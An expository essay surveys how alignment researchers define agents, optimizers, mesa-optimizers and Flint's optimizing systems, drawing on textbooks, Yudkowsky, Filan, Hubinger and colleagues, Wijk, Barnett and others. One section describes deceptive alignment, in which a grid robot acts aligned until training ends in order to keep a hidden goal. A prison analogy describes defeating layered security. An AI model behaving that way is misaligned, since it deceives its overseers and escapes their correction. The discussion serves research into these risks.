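# Optimizers, mesa-optimizers and agents: how alignment writers tell them apart

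## What "agent" and "optimization" meant before 2019

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers and users intend. People who write about it often call the systems that worry them most "agents" or "optimizers". Both words refer to things that push the world toward some outcome, and a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is clearly both. Other cases are less clear. Evolution produces organisms that are very good at reproducing, yet few people would call evolution an agent. Hardly anyone fears thermostats, though some textbooks classify them as agents.

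Alignment writers have tried several times to distinguish "agent" from "optimization". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimizer by the kind of algorithm it runs internally. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defined optimization as something a whole physical system does, with no separate optimizer in it. Both definitions address problems in an older vocabulary that came partly from AI textbooks and partly from blog posts.

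This report uses three terms from machine learning. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model scores better on an objective the programmers have chosen. The learned algorithm is the procedure the trained model carries out, which nobody wrote by hand. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what a system observes to what it does.

### Two senses of "agent"

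The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent broadly, as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators, which are motors, screens or any other means of changing its surroundings. This definition includes a person, who has eyes and hands, and a program that takes in keystrokes and writes files. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. A thermostat fits the definition because it senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off.

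David Poole and Alan Mackworth use "agent" even more broadly in their textbook. Its opening section, *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), counts worms, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries as agents, and even allows for wind and rain eroding a landscape.

Both books accept this breadth. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analyzing systems and warn against using it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They say one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. *Environments & Agents*, a set of course notes that draws on the 2022 edition, says a calculator is technically an agent but that treating it as one doesn't help in designing it. Poole and Mackworth treat goals similarly. *Agents Situated in Environments* describes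 a purposive agent as one that prefers some states of the world to others and acts to bring them about, but it calls whether a given agent is purposive "a modeling assumption". That assumption may suit a drug-sniffing dog in one application but not a dog in another.

Usage was never uniform. In slides for a University of Texas course, Patrick MacAlpine listed the thermostat among things that are not intelligent agents, along with the telephone and the pencil. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, repeated Carl Hewitt's remark that agent researchers find the question "what is an agent?" embarrassing in the way that mainstream AI researchers find "what is intelligence?" embarrassing. They distinguished a weak and a stronger sense of the word. An agent in the weak sense is a computer system that runs without direct human intervention, communicates with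 other agents, responds to changes around it and sometimes takes the initiative. In the stronger sense, researchers also describe or build the system using concepts that normally apply to people, such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings thought an agent in this sense needed at least one attitude about how things are, such as a belief, and one that guides action, such as a desire.

The usual sense in alignment writing is close to the stronger one. An agent is a unified thing that has goals and uses a model of the world to make plans. Flint describes this picture as one of "unitary entities" that take in observations and send out actions but are otherwise separate from their environment. A program that identifies faces in photographs does not fit this picture. Flint reports that Eric Drexler, who has argued that most economically important AI systems are not agents, would call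 the program intelligent but not an agent. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, it could count as an agent just as the calculator does, with pixels as its percepts and a printed name as its action.

The thicker sense matters for safety because an agent in that sense can find actions that nobody foresaw. If someone leaves a window open in January, a thermostat can only keep the furnace running. A different controller could predict how the house will cool, what the residents will do and what each of its own options would lead to, then pick the plan that best keeps the house at 20 degrees. If it also controls the locks, it might lock the windows.

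### Behavior or structure

A definition of "agent" or "optimization" can describe what a system does or how it works inside. Russell and Norvig's chapter describes agents in both ways. The agent function is an external description, a table that gives the agent's action for every possible history of percepts. The agent program is the code that produces those actions on a physical machine. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Its agent function is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

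A programmer could implement that function as an if-then rule, a stored table, or a planner that simulates each move, scores the results and always chooses the same action as the other two programs. A behavioral definition has to give all three programs the same label because they do the same things, but a structural definition can single out the planner.

The difference matters in practice because a tester only ever fills in part of the table, which is infinite unless one limits the length of the histories. Two learned policies can agree on every test and behave differently later. Training makes this worse because a programmer who trains a model gets a working policy without having written, or necessarily understood, the program behind it.

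Poole and Mackworth take the behavioral view, holding that an agent "is judged solely by how it acts" and that acting intelligently is the same as being intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this way of thinking its best-known form, the intentional stance. To adopt it, you treat an object as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On Dennett's account, as Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object whose behavior we can usefully predict in this way is an intentional system, so we can identify one without examining its internal workings.

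The intentional stance can be applied to very simple devices. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett explains a thermostat's closing a switch by saying that it perceives that the room is colder than 65 degrees, wants the room to be exactly 65 degrees, and believes that a closed switch will warm it. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an even simpler example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who imagined treating a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because we understand the mechanism and have a simpler account of it.

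Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve "agent" for a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This excludes the light switch, but what counts as simplest depends partly on what the observer knows, so the same machine could be an agent to a newcomer and a mechanism to its engineer. They point out that complete knowledge does not always help, since someone with the full technical description of a computer would still not use it to explain why a menu opened after a mouse click. Even so, an engineer who asks whether a trained model is dangerous would not expect the answer to depend on how much the engineer knows about its workings.

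### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization

"Optimization" had a separate history in alignment writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, started from the thought that if you know what a powerful intelligence prefers, you can predict that the world will end up somewhere high in its preferences. He then proposed a way to put a number on this. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure of how large the space of outcomes is. With equally likely outcomes, you count those that rank at least as high as the one that actually happened and compare that count with the total:

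optimization power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a process hits the very best. Only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is that good, and 1,024 is 2^10, so the process scores 10 bits. If it hits the sixteenth best, 16 outcomes are at least that good, which is 1 in 64, or 2^6, so it scores 6 bits. Hitting the worst scores 0. Each additional bit means the target is half the size. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the raw improbabilities of real achievements are too unwieldy to use directly. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

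If the ranking is reversed, the same outcome scores 0 bits instead of 10. The number measures an outcome against somebody's preferences, so it can't be used to determine whether anybody with preferences was there. Yudkowsky refers to "the agent or optimization process's preference ordering", which allows for processes that are not minds but still requires the ranking to belong to something. Flint interprets the measure as depending on an agent's preferences, which seems fair for the cases Yudkowsky mostly discusses.

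Yudkowsky saw that even a random outcome could be attributed to a mind that wanted it. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has about a one in a billion chance of coming up, so a mind that wanted exactly that string would deserve credit for 30 bits of optimization. He proposed a compression test, under which talk of a mind and its wants is justified only if it shortens the total description of what happens, including the description of the wants. A mind that wanted one random string fails this test, because stating its desire takes as long as writing out the string. Yudkowsky said that this criterion tells us when to take the intentional stance, and he added the further condition that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. A coin that always lands heads fails this condition, because its behavior can be described more simply without saying that it wants to land heads.

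The measure therefore depended on a behavioral test of agency. Yudkowsky called this condition epistemic more than physical, because a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to take the intentional stance toward a human being. It could model the regularities of our brains like moving parts in a machine.

The number also doesn't measure how a process reached its result. One reader of the post compared an optimizer that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest peak among many. If random choice would do equally well in both landscapes, the two optimizers get the same score, although finding the highest of many peaks seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, and that he was not trying to describe a space's structure relative to a particular search method. Another reader objected to using the score as evidence that an optimizer is present.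 If any optimizer present would have achieved 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though random choice would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### Filan's bottle cap and liver

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan imagined a programmer using deep reinforcement learning, which selects a neural network for the reward it earns in some environment. Without the programmer's knowledge, the selected network does its own optimization, picking actions that score well on a metric that has so far tracked the reward closely. Once deployed, it might steer the world toward unwelcome outcomes. To detect such networks, Filan wanted a better definition of optimization, one that would let someone tell from an algorithm's source code whether it was optimizing.

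A definition based on the intentional stance fails that requirement. Under such a definition, a system is an optimizer if we cannot usefully predict its behavior mechanically but can predict it by assuming that it nearly optimizes some objective. The system would then not be an optimizer to anyone who has its source code and can compute what it will do.

Filan then turned to definitions based on a system's effects, and counted Yudkowsky's among them. Under these definitions, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist, or were doing some other random thing. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* reproduces a popular summary of Yudkowsky's idea that fits this description closely, because it compares the outcome with what would happen if the process "were not present". Yudkowsky's original formula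 fits less closely, because it compares the outcome with a random draw from the possible outcomes.

Filan's opening counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is the lid of a water bottle. If the lid is missing, loose or punctured, the water will probably evaporate or spill. With the lid on, the water stays in the bottle. By the effects test, the lid is optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thought this plainly wrong, because the lid is a rigid object and the optimizer is whoever designed it. Hubinger and colleagues later agreed that the lid is not an optimizer, because it runs no optimization algorithm. The example shows that an effects test cannot distinguish something produced by optimization from something that optimizes.

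Filan admitted that the lid does not refute Yudkowsky, who could reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description. But Filan disliked this reply because he thought a system that pursues an objective imperfectly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should still count as an optimizer.

His other example is meant to close off that route. The liver is complicated and hard to describe. Without a working liver, Filan would be dead and his bank balance would be much lower. With the rest of his body held fixed, it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer, so it looks close to optimal for that purpose. Yet it seems wrong to say that a liver is optimizing a bank balance. It breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps digestion, and these affect his bank balance through a long chain of causes. The liver promotes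 countless other things in the same way, including every other project its owner has, so we can't use its effects alone to pick out which of them it is optimizing.

Readers proposed repairs. One suggested that a lid or a liver is only downstream from an optimizer, but defined "downstream" by the same comparison of effects, so the liver would still wrongly count as downstream from an optimizer of Filan's income. Another wanted to treat the liver as a health optimizer, since it affects money through its effect on health, and to penalize complicated descriptions. But the commenter said the medical scientist would still prefer the list of chemical functions, so the answer again depends on the observer. A third proposal required an optimizer to sense the state of some system, to have at least two options that affect it, and to connect sensing to acting in a way that tends to raise an objective.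 The lid fails because it has no senses and can do only one thing. The liver isn't an optimizer of income because it senses the state of the blood, not of a bank account. This repair works fairly well on both examples, but it brings back sensors and actuators, which make up most of the textbook definition of an agent.

In the most radical reply, a commenter argued that optimizers exist only in the mind of a person who anthropomorphizes. Bubbles in boiling water are born, grow, split and die much as bacteria do, the commenter said, and we stop seeing them as alive because we know how they work. The counterexample given in the thread was the UCB algorithm, a short rule for choosing among uncertain options such as slot machines. We can understand it completely and build it at will, yet it still looks like an optimization algorithm. That seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with any view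 that a thing stops being an optimizer once we understand it.

Filan took the lesson to be that a good definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm a physical system implements. His model case was gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to its current guess, because one can tell from the procedure that each change improves the objective a little. He wanted to be able to tell whether a system is an optimizer without running it, since part of the purpose of a definition is to avoid running dangerous systems, but he did not have such a definition. Flint would later refuse to say whether the liver is an optimizer, and ask only about the larger system around it. Filan continued to think that a system's internals matter. His post had set out to define optimization, and in a later review of it he described the worldview behind it as "agency is a mechanical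 fact about the workings of a system".

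## The 2019 definition of an optimizer by internal search

Filan had asked for a definition that refers to the algorithm inside a system, and Hubinger and colleagues offered one the following year. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The options can be outputs, plans, strategies or policies.

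Under this definition, an optimizer searches a set of options using an objective function, a rule that gives each option a score. The system has to contain that rule explicitly. It isn't enough that an onlooker could describe the system as if it followed one. The definition therefore concerns the algorithm the system physically runs, which its inputs and outputs alone can't reveal. Of the three programs for the vacuum cleaner, only the planner is an optimizer in this sense.

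Hubinger and colleagues apply the definition to a range of cases:

| System | What it searches | What scores the options | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Possible parameters for a model | The training objective | Yes |
| Planning algorithm | Possible plans | How well each plan's predicted outcome fits a goal | Yes |
| Image classifier | In general, nothing | Nothing | No |
| Bottle cap | Nothing | Nothing | No |
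| Plant | Nothing; it follows heuristics that evolution selected | Nothing | No |
| Human | Possible courses of action | An objective stored in the brain | Yes |

An optimizer produced each system marked "no" in the table. A person searched through possible tools and chose the bottle cap, and gradient descent searched for the classifier's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is optimized to do, which they call its purpose, from what it optimizes for, which they call its goal. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, and the same would be true of Filan's liver, which evolution shaped but which does no searching itself.

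Human evolution illustrates their concern. Evolution selects organisms, roughly, for how well they spread their genes. It produced brains that run their own searches, and those brains pursue food, company and much else, but rarely the frequency of their own genes in the population. Some people decide not to have children. In the paper's terms, evolution is a base optimizer and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer with a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny, and their critics attacked it directly.

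### The objective inside and the objective an observer sees

In machine learning the base optimizer is usually gradient descent. Programmers choose its objective but not the mesa-objective, which is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to pick among its own outputs. Training favors any mesa-objective that produces good scores on the training examples. Suppose a system learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and earns a point for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score. If the doors later turn blue and someone scatters red objects around the maze, a system with the second objective will navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

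The behavioral objective is the one a system appears to pursue. More precisely, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a system's reward from its behavior, would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective. A bottle cap perfectly maximizes a function that equals 1 when the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, but you learn nothing about bottle caps from knowing this. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective to be more informative, because the system selects its outputs to score well on one criterion.

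The two objectives can still differ for anyone who has seen only part of the behavior. One of the paper's examples is a robot that runs five times on a three-by-three grid. The programmers want it to reach corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five runs. Training can modify the robot only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can reach B three times. A robot that knew this would go to A until training ended, and an observer of the first two runs would infer the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

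Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a related reason for caring about how a system works internally. Mikulik wrote that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective is "a leaky abstraction", a simplified description that fails in places. If you know only that a system looks as if it pursues X, you don't know why the description works or when it will stop working. Knowing that the system evaluates X internally and uses the result to decide lets you at least expect trouble where that evaluation fails to connect with the rest of the system, for example where its model of the environment is wrong.

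### Why "optimizer" and not "agent"

Hubinger and colleagues never explicitly reject the word "agent" or explain why they chose "optimizer" instead, so readers have to infer the reasons from related choices.

The term "mesa-optimizer" was meant to replace "optimization daemon", which Yudkowsky had used for much the same worry. *Risks from Learned Optimization* avoids the older term because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and so carried "anthropomorphic connotations". The paper also warns against taking "mesa-optimizer" to mean "subagent". A mesa-optimizer is the trained network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and not a smaller agent inside it. Most of the paper's discussion also doesn't treat the training process as an intelligent agent that decides to create another one. Hubinger later made the same point in a reply to a reader of *clarifying inner alignment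 terminology*, a post defining terms for the field. Gradient descent "really isn't itself an agent in a meaningful sense", Hubinger wrote, and it isn't "trying" to do anything in particular.

The other likely reason is that the paper was written to answer when training will produce a mesa-optimizer. Asking when training will produce an agent in the textbook sense is less interesting, because any trained policy that takes in observations and puts out actions is already an agent. Such a policy may or may not run a search, and one can reason about what would make training favor search.

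The paper's toy model shows what this reasoning looks like. Imagine an environment with N different situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, in Yudkowsky's sense. The learned algorithm can add x bits of its own in whatever situation it meets, but building an algorithm that can do so uses up f(x) of the training budget. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, so each situation receives

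(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits in total. Suppose every bit of search at run time costs 10 bits of training. With two situations, that bit takes away 5 bits of tuning from each and gives back 1, so a system tuned in advance does better. With 100 situations it takes away a tenth of a bit and still gives back 1, and search wins easily. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on many questionable simplifications, but it does give a reason to expect more mesa-optimizers as tasks become more varied.

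"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a second pressure toward mesa-optimizers, the bias of training methods toward simple models. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a general procedure for finding paths, so a bias toward short descriptions could produce a general maze-solver even if training included only one maze. A penalty on running time would push the other way, toward heuristics worked out in advance. A lookup table, which learns each answer separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

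The paper still uses "agent" in the ordinary sense of its field, to mean the thing that acts in an environment, and some agents in this sense are optimizers. It calls one of its example systems "a Q-learning agent" and describes the robot on the grid as "the agent, which is a mesa-optimizer".

### Hubinger's case against a behavioral definition

Hubinger defended the choice more fully in 2021 on AXRP, Filan's podcast. Hubinger said that a behavioral definition such as the intentional stance makes it hard to work out how likely training is to produce an optimizer, though such a definition isn't necessarily wrong. That likelihood depends partly on how simple the optimizer would be, which you can't judge without knowing what it looks like inside.

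Filan objected that gradient descent selects mainly on behavior and that researchers understand little about what goes on inside neural networks, so it might be easier to predict how trained systems will behave than how they will work internally. Hubinger agreed with this description of machine learning and called the focus on behavior a problem, but he replied that behavior during training can't distinguish the cases that matter.

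The example was again a maze, this time with a green arrow marking the exit. A system trains on many small mazes, then faces larger ones with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, which is a failure of capability. If it can still find its way around, it may go to the exit, as intended, or to the arrow. A system that would go to the exit and one that would go to the arrow behave identically throughout training, so they earn identical scores. The training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to settle on one kind of model over others that fit the data equally well, must therefore determine which one training produces. Hubinger argued that these biases act on a model's internals, so one has to examine the internals.

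This seems right as an argument for looking inside the network. It is a weaker argument for looking for search in particular, since a network of simple arrow-following habits would fail in the larger mazes the same way. Hubinger did say that training should often find search, because search generalizes well and is fairly simple, but that prediction could turn out false.

Hubinger and colleagues say that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. They write in a footnote that their underlying worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A system might therefore push steadily toward one outcome without searching, or search constantly without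 pursuing anything in particular.

Borderline cases soon came up. One was the DQN agent, a common type of game-playing system. Its network estimates the future reward from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Because this is a search over a handful of options using an internal score, Mikulik thought it might count as "rudimentary optimization", but admitted to being quite confused about it. The paper seems to imply that it doesn't count, since its discussion of chess describes a plain DQN agent becoming a mesa-optimizer by learning to do something like a tree search inside its network.

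### Wijk's restatement without agents

Hjalmar Wijk's *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* (2019) describes the alignment problem without relying on the disputed terms agency, goals and optimization. "Prosaic" here means building powerful AI with roughly today's methods, using large amounts of computation to make up for our limited understanding of intelligence.

In Wijk's simplified picture, developers have a large space of possible models, a prior that makes some models more likely than others, and a test. They draw models at random until one passes. The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations the model will later face, so the model may fail in the rest. The failure is benign if the model does something random or stupid that has little effect on the world, and malign if it generalizes competently but in an unwanted way, with possibly catastrophic effects.

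Wijk's example of a malign failure is a robot for clearing garbage dumps. Its designers run simulations until they find a design that removes all the garbage. Once released, the robot does this by building self-replicating, garbage-eating nanobots, which go on to consume the Earth. The robot can do nothing except build those nanobots. It is not generally intelligent and has no plan for the Earth. Wijk admits the story is contrived, but it illustrates that a catastrophe needn't involve anything most people would call an agent. Alignment then means preventing malign failures while getting rid of benign ones. This is hard because changes that help a model generalize well also tend to help it generalize competently in the wrong direction.

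In the second half of the post, Wijk returned to agency with a hypothesis. If the prior favors simple models strongly enough and the test covers a wide enough range of situations, a large share of the models that pass will internally maximize expected utility, meaning they choose whatever action has the best average outcome according to some fixed scoring function. If this is true, avoiding malign failures is largely a matter of avoiding misaligned mesa-optimizers, and writers were justified in focusing on goals and optimizers. Wijk also proposed a weaker version, that developers will at least be able to find some setup that yields such models. Wijk doubted both versions, because real systems have limited computing power and are part of the world they act on, which may make them differ from this idealized agent.

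A reader remarked that one could equally see a thermostat as optimizing its environment or the environment as optimizing the thermostat. Wijk replied that the post was about "a concrete type of computation", which involves storing models of the world and goals, and actively searching for actions that further those goals. A thermostat does none of this. Hubinger and colleagues start from optimizers and ask when training produces them. Wijk keeps the structural definition but starts from failures of generalization, and leaves open how many of those failures optimizers will cause.

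### Barnett's objections

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (Barnett, 2019), Matthew Barnett used Wijk's vocabulary to argue that the 2019 definition leaves out too much. People are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers, but Barnett argued that most human optimization is implicit. In the comments, Barnett added that a brain making a decision usually considers at most three or four alternatives, so heuristics have already narrowed the options before any selection begins. Barnett also saw little reason to think the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective function.

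Barnett's other counterexample was a small neural network trained in a maze game with chests and keys. Going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward, so the network may learn to follow walls until it sees a key and then move toward it. It would then have learned the wrong objective, which is the kind of failure that Hubinger and colleagues describe, even though it hardly searches. Barnett proposed talking about malign generalization instead, defined as an outcome so bad that we would have preferred the system to fail completely.

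Wei Dai objected that the September 11 attackers had surely searched through possible plans for ones that served an objective, and asked Barnett for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett replied that ordinary human action, such as walking around or working at a job, is nothing like such a search. Dai then asked why an objective encoded in the connections of a neural network shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett took "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the information, and predicted that nobody would easily extract a coherent reward function from a human brain. The paper doesn't settle which reading of "explicitly represented" is correct, and whether humans are optimizers depends heavily on the answer.

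Another commenter suggested that it might not matter how much of a person's behavior is explicit optimization. In the example, a prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans an escape, so the five layers hold her 99.999% of the time. Alice thinks only about escaping. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. Bob resembles Carol psychologically, but for the prison's architect he is much closer to Alice, because either will eventually engineer a situation in which all five layers fail together. The example is a good reply to the claim that humans are too heuristic to be dangerous optimizers. It is a weaker defense of the definition, because a method that looks for one clean objective in a system's weights might fail on somebody like Bob. Barnett, crediting Rohin Shah, argued that the paper's definition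 encourages researchers to try extracting a network's objective, which becomes much harder if the network has no explicit objective.

Barnett answered the request for an example in *malign generalization without internal search* (2020). A simulated lunar lander trains with landing pads that are always red. It learns a few fixed rules, such as firing the right thruster slightly harder than the left when red ground lies to the left. When it later encounters a blue pad and a red crater, it steers skillfully into the crater. A more capable agent could have the same outer structure, with a long list of rules for recognizing situations and powerful subroutines for carrying out its responses.

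Hubinger replied that this was just optimization with an objective that changes from case to case and that researchers could read fairly easily. Hubinger also thought that a system would need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, but was "pretty uncertain" about it. Barnett objected that by that standard one could call a calculator an optimizer of its own outputs. The objection is fair for the lander. But Barnett's more capable agent gets some of its power from subroutines that may themselves search, so it isn't an example of a dangerous system without search. At most, it is an example of a dangerous system whose failure comes from some part other than the search.

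### What Mikulik would give up

Mikulik was sympathetic to Barnett and separated two claims that the paper had treated as one. The first, which Mikulik labelled "Optimisers" and was happy to drop, is that agents are well described as optimizers. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that a trained system's own goals will in general differ from the reward it was trained on, however the system is best described. Humans are consistent with the second claim, because we can see that people want things other than spreading their genes without finding a search algorithm in the brain. Mikulik thought that malign generalization alone was an inadequate replacement because it makes no reference to goals, and expected solutions to require some definite view of how agents are structured.

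Shah replied with three levels of worry, in a comment that *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* preserves under Shah's name:

- At the most general level, the trained system generalizes badly in some arbitrary way.
- At the middle level, it generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call the system goal-directed, and its goal, judged by the intentional stance, differs from the training objective.
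- At the most specific level, it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function.

Shah thought the 2019 paper left most people worrying about the most specific level, and wanted them to worry about the middle level and test their proposed solutions against it. A solution that works only on systems with a readable utility function could fail on many others that are just as dangerous. Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted to usually meaning the middle level when saying "mesa-optimiser", though that doesn't strictly fit the definition.

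Barnett suggested making this official by redefining the term in terms of the intentional stance. Mikulik wanted a word that people could use without taking a view on what goals are, and pointed out that goals might be more than an observer's interpretation, since neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the role of goals.

Hubinger kept the narrow meaning in a later post on terminology. When Mikulik asked which sense was intended, Hubinger said that a mesa-optimizer is something "mechanistically implementing search". In Hubinger's view, humans probably count but are "fairly non-central", and a bag of heuristics probably doesn't count unless the heuristics guide some kind of planning. The post uses "inner alignment" only for mesa-optimizers and introduces "objective robustness" for the wider problem. Because the post defines the wider problem through the behavioral objective,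 it can arise in systems that never search.

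## Flint's optimizing systems, with no separate optimizer

Barnett and Shah worried that a dangerous system might not contain an explicit search. The definition in *The ground of optimization* doesn't require one. Flint starts by asking what a program solving a mathematical problem has in common with a team building a house. Flint imagines the builders sealed in a chamber with food, beds, power, materials and a blueprint, and treats everything inside as one physical system. Left alone, the system will tend to end up containing a house that matches the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders will put them back the next day, and the system will still end up containing that house.

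The definition has four parts:

- The configuration space is the set of all the ways the system could be arranged.
- The target configuration set contains the arrangements the system tends toward, such as those with a finished house.
- The basin of attraction is a larger set of arrangements from which the system heads for the targets. For the house, it includes any arrangement with living builders and usable materials.
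- A perturbation is a change that someone or something makes to the system along the way.

An optimizing system tends to move into the target set from anywhere in the basin, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. Flint acknowledges that this is close to the mathematical idea of a dynamical system with an attractor. Most physical systems don't qualify. If you nudge one ball while several are bouncing around a billiard table, they will come to rest somewhere else. If you nudge a satellite, it settles into a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable an outcome is, while Flint mainly cares whether the system would still reach the target set after being perturbed.

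Flint says that an optimizing system dies when something pushes it out of its basin of attraction, and describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin.

### Giving up "optimizer" as well as "agent"

Flint starts from neither agents nor optimizers, because both words assume that you can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized, such as a mind and its world. Flint calls these parts the engine and the object of optimization. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, had already described the problems this division causes when an agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings. For example, an agent that assumes its thinking affects the world only through its official actions will struggle to reason about improving its own thinking. Flint's definition therefore applies to the whole system, whether or not it contains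 anything like an agent.

This is why Flint won't say whether Filan's liver is an optimizer. A person trying to earn money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, since the person can get around many obstacles to earning it. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint thinks that asking whether it is the part doing the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimizer, since it reliably keeps the body in balance, but that it doesn't optimize its owner's income. Flint avoids wrongly calling the liver an optimizer of income, but also gives up the fairly natural idea that a liver optimizes something.

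Flint still considers "optimizer" a useful word for people designing intelligent systems, but warns against treating it as a basic category and expecting "is X an optimizer?" to always have an answer.

### Computing the square root of two

The simplest worked example in *The ground of optimization* is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. Its objective is (x² − 2)², which is 0 when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). At each step, the program multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from its current estimate:

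new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

If the estimate starts at 1, the first step gives 1.004, and after roughly 1,300 steps the estimate is close enough to √2 for the program to stop. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and the estimate falls back toward √2. Most other programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a central variable mid-run.

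Flint says the final output would be identical down to the last bit if the program had time to converge fully. The code stops slightly early, once the slope is smaller than 0.00000001, so an estimate that comes down from 3 and one that climbs from 1 agree to only about eight decimal places. Flint conceded this when a reader asked about the last digit.

The basin is a bigger problem. Flint describes it as every number the computer can represent, with √2 as the single target, but the formula gives different results:

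| Starting estimate | Next estimates | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, … | √2 |
| 3 | 2.916, … | √2 |
| 0 | None, because the slope is 0 | Stops at 0 |
| −1 | −1.004, … | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84, … | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46, … | √2 |
| 25 | −37.3, 170, … | Grows without limit |

Positive starting estimates up to about 15.9 settle on the positive root. Beyond that, the first step overshoots zero, and the estimate may settle on either root. If the starting estimate is further from zero than √502, or about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the program never finds an answer.

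This is consistent with the definition, which allows limited basins and several targets. One can restrict the basin to positive numbers below 15.9, or count both roots as targets and exclude the bad starting points. But it shows that a system's apparent purpose isn't enough to determine its basin. Finding the basin takes some calculation even for a program of a few lines, and nobody could do the same calculation for a robot or a large neural network.

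### The ball, the robot and the tree

Flint compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if pushed along the way. A barrier across the slope would stop it, and so would turning the ball into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. The system with the robot is therefore more robust, and Flint takes this to mean that optimization comes in degrees.

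Duality is the degree to which you can separate the engine of optimization from the object being optimized. In the second system, the robot is the engine and the ball is the object. This separation brings new weaknesses, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball without a robot from reaching the bottom.

Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system with no optimizer in it. A tree grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it may sprout a new trunk if you cut it off at the base. But it has almost no duality, because no part of it grows the rest. Flint considers natural selection and DNA as possible optimizers and rejects both. Natural selection explains where the tree came from, but it doesn't make this tree grow. DNA can't do anything without the rest of the cell, and every cell has a copy, so damaging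 a few copies has little effect. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants don't optimize, because they don't search.

A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. If you flip a sign in the robot's code, the robot will work to put the ball at the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest. No microscopic change will make a plain ball roll somewhere else. The tree is in between, because you could change the shape of its leaves by changing its genes, but you would have to change them in all its cells at once.

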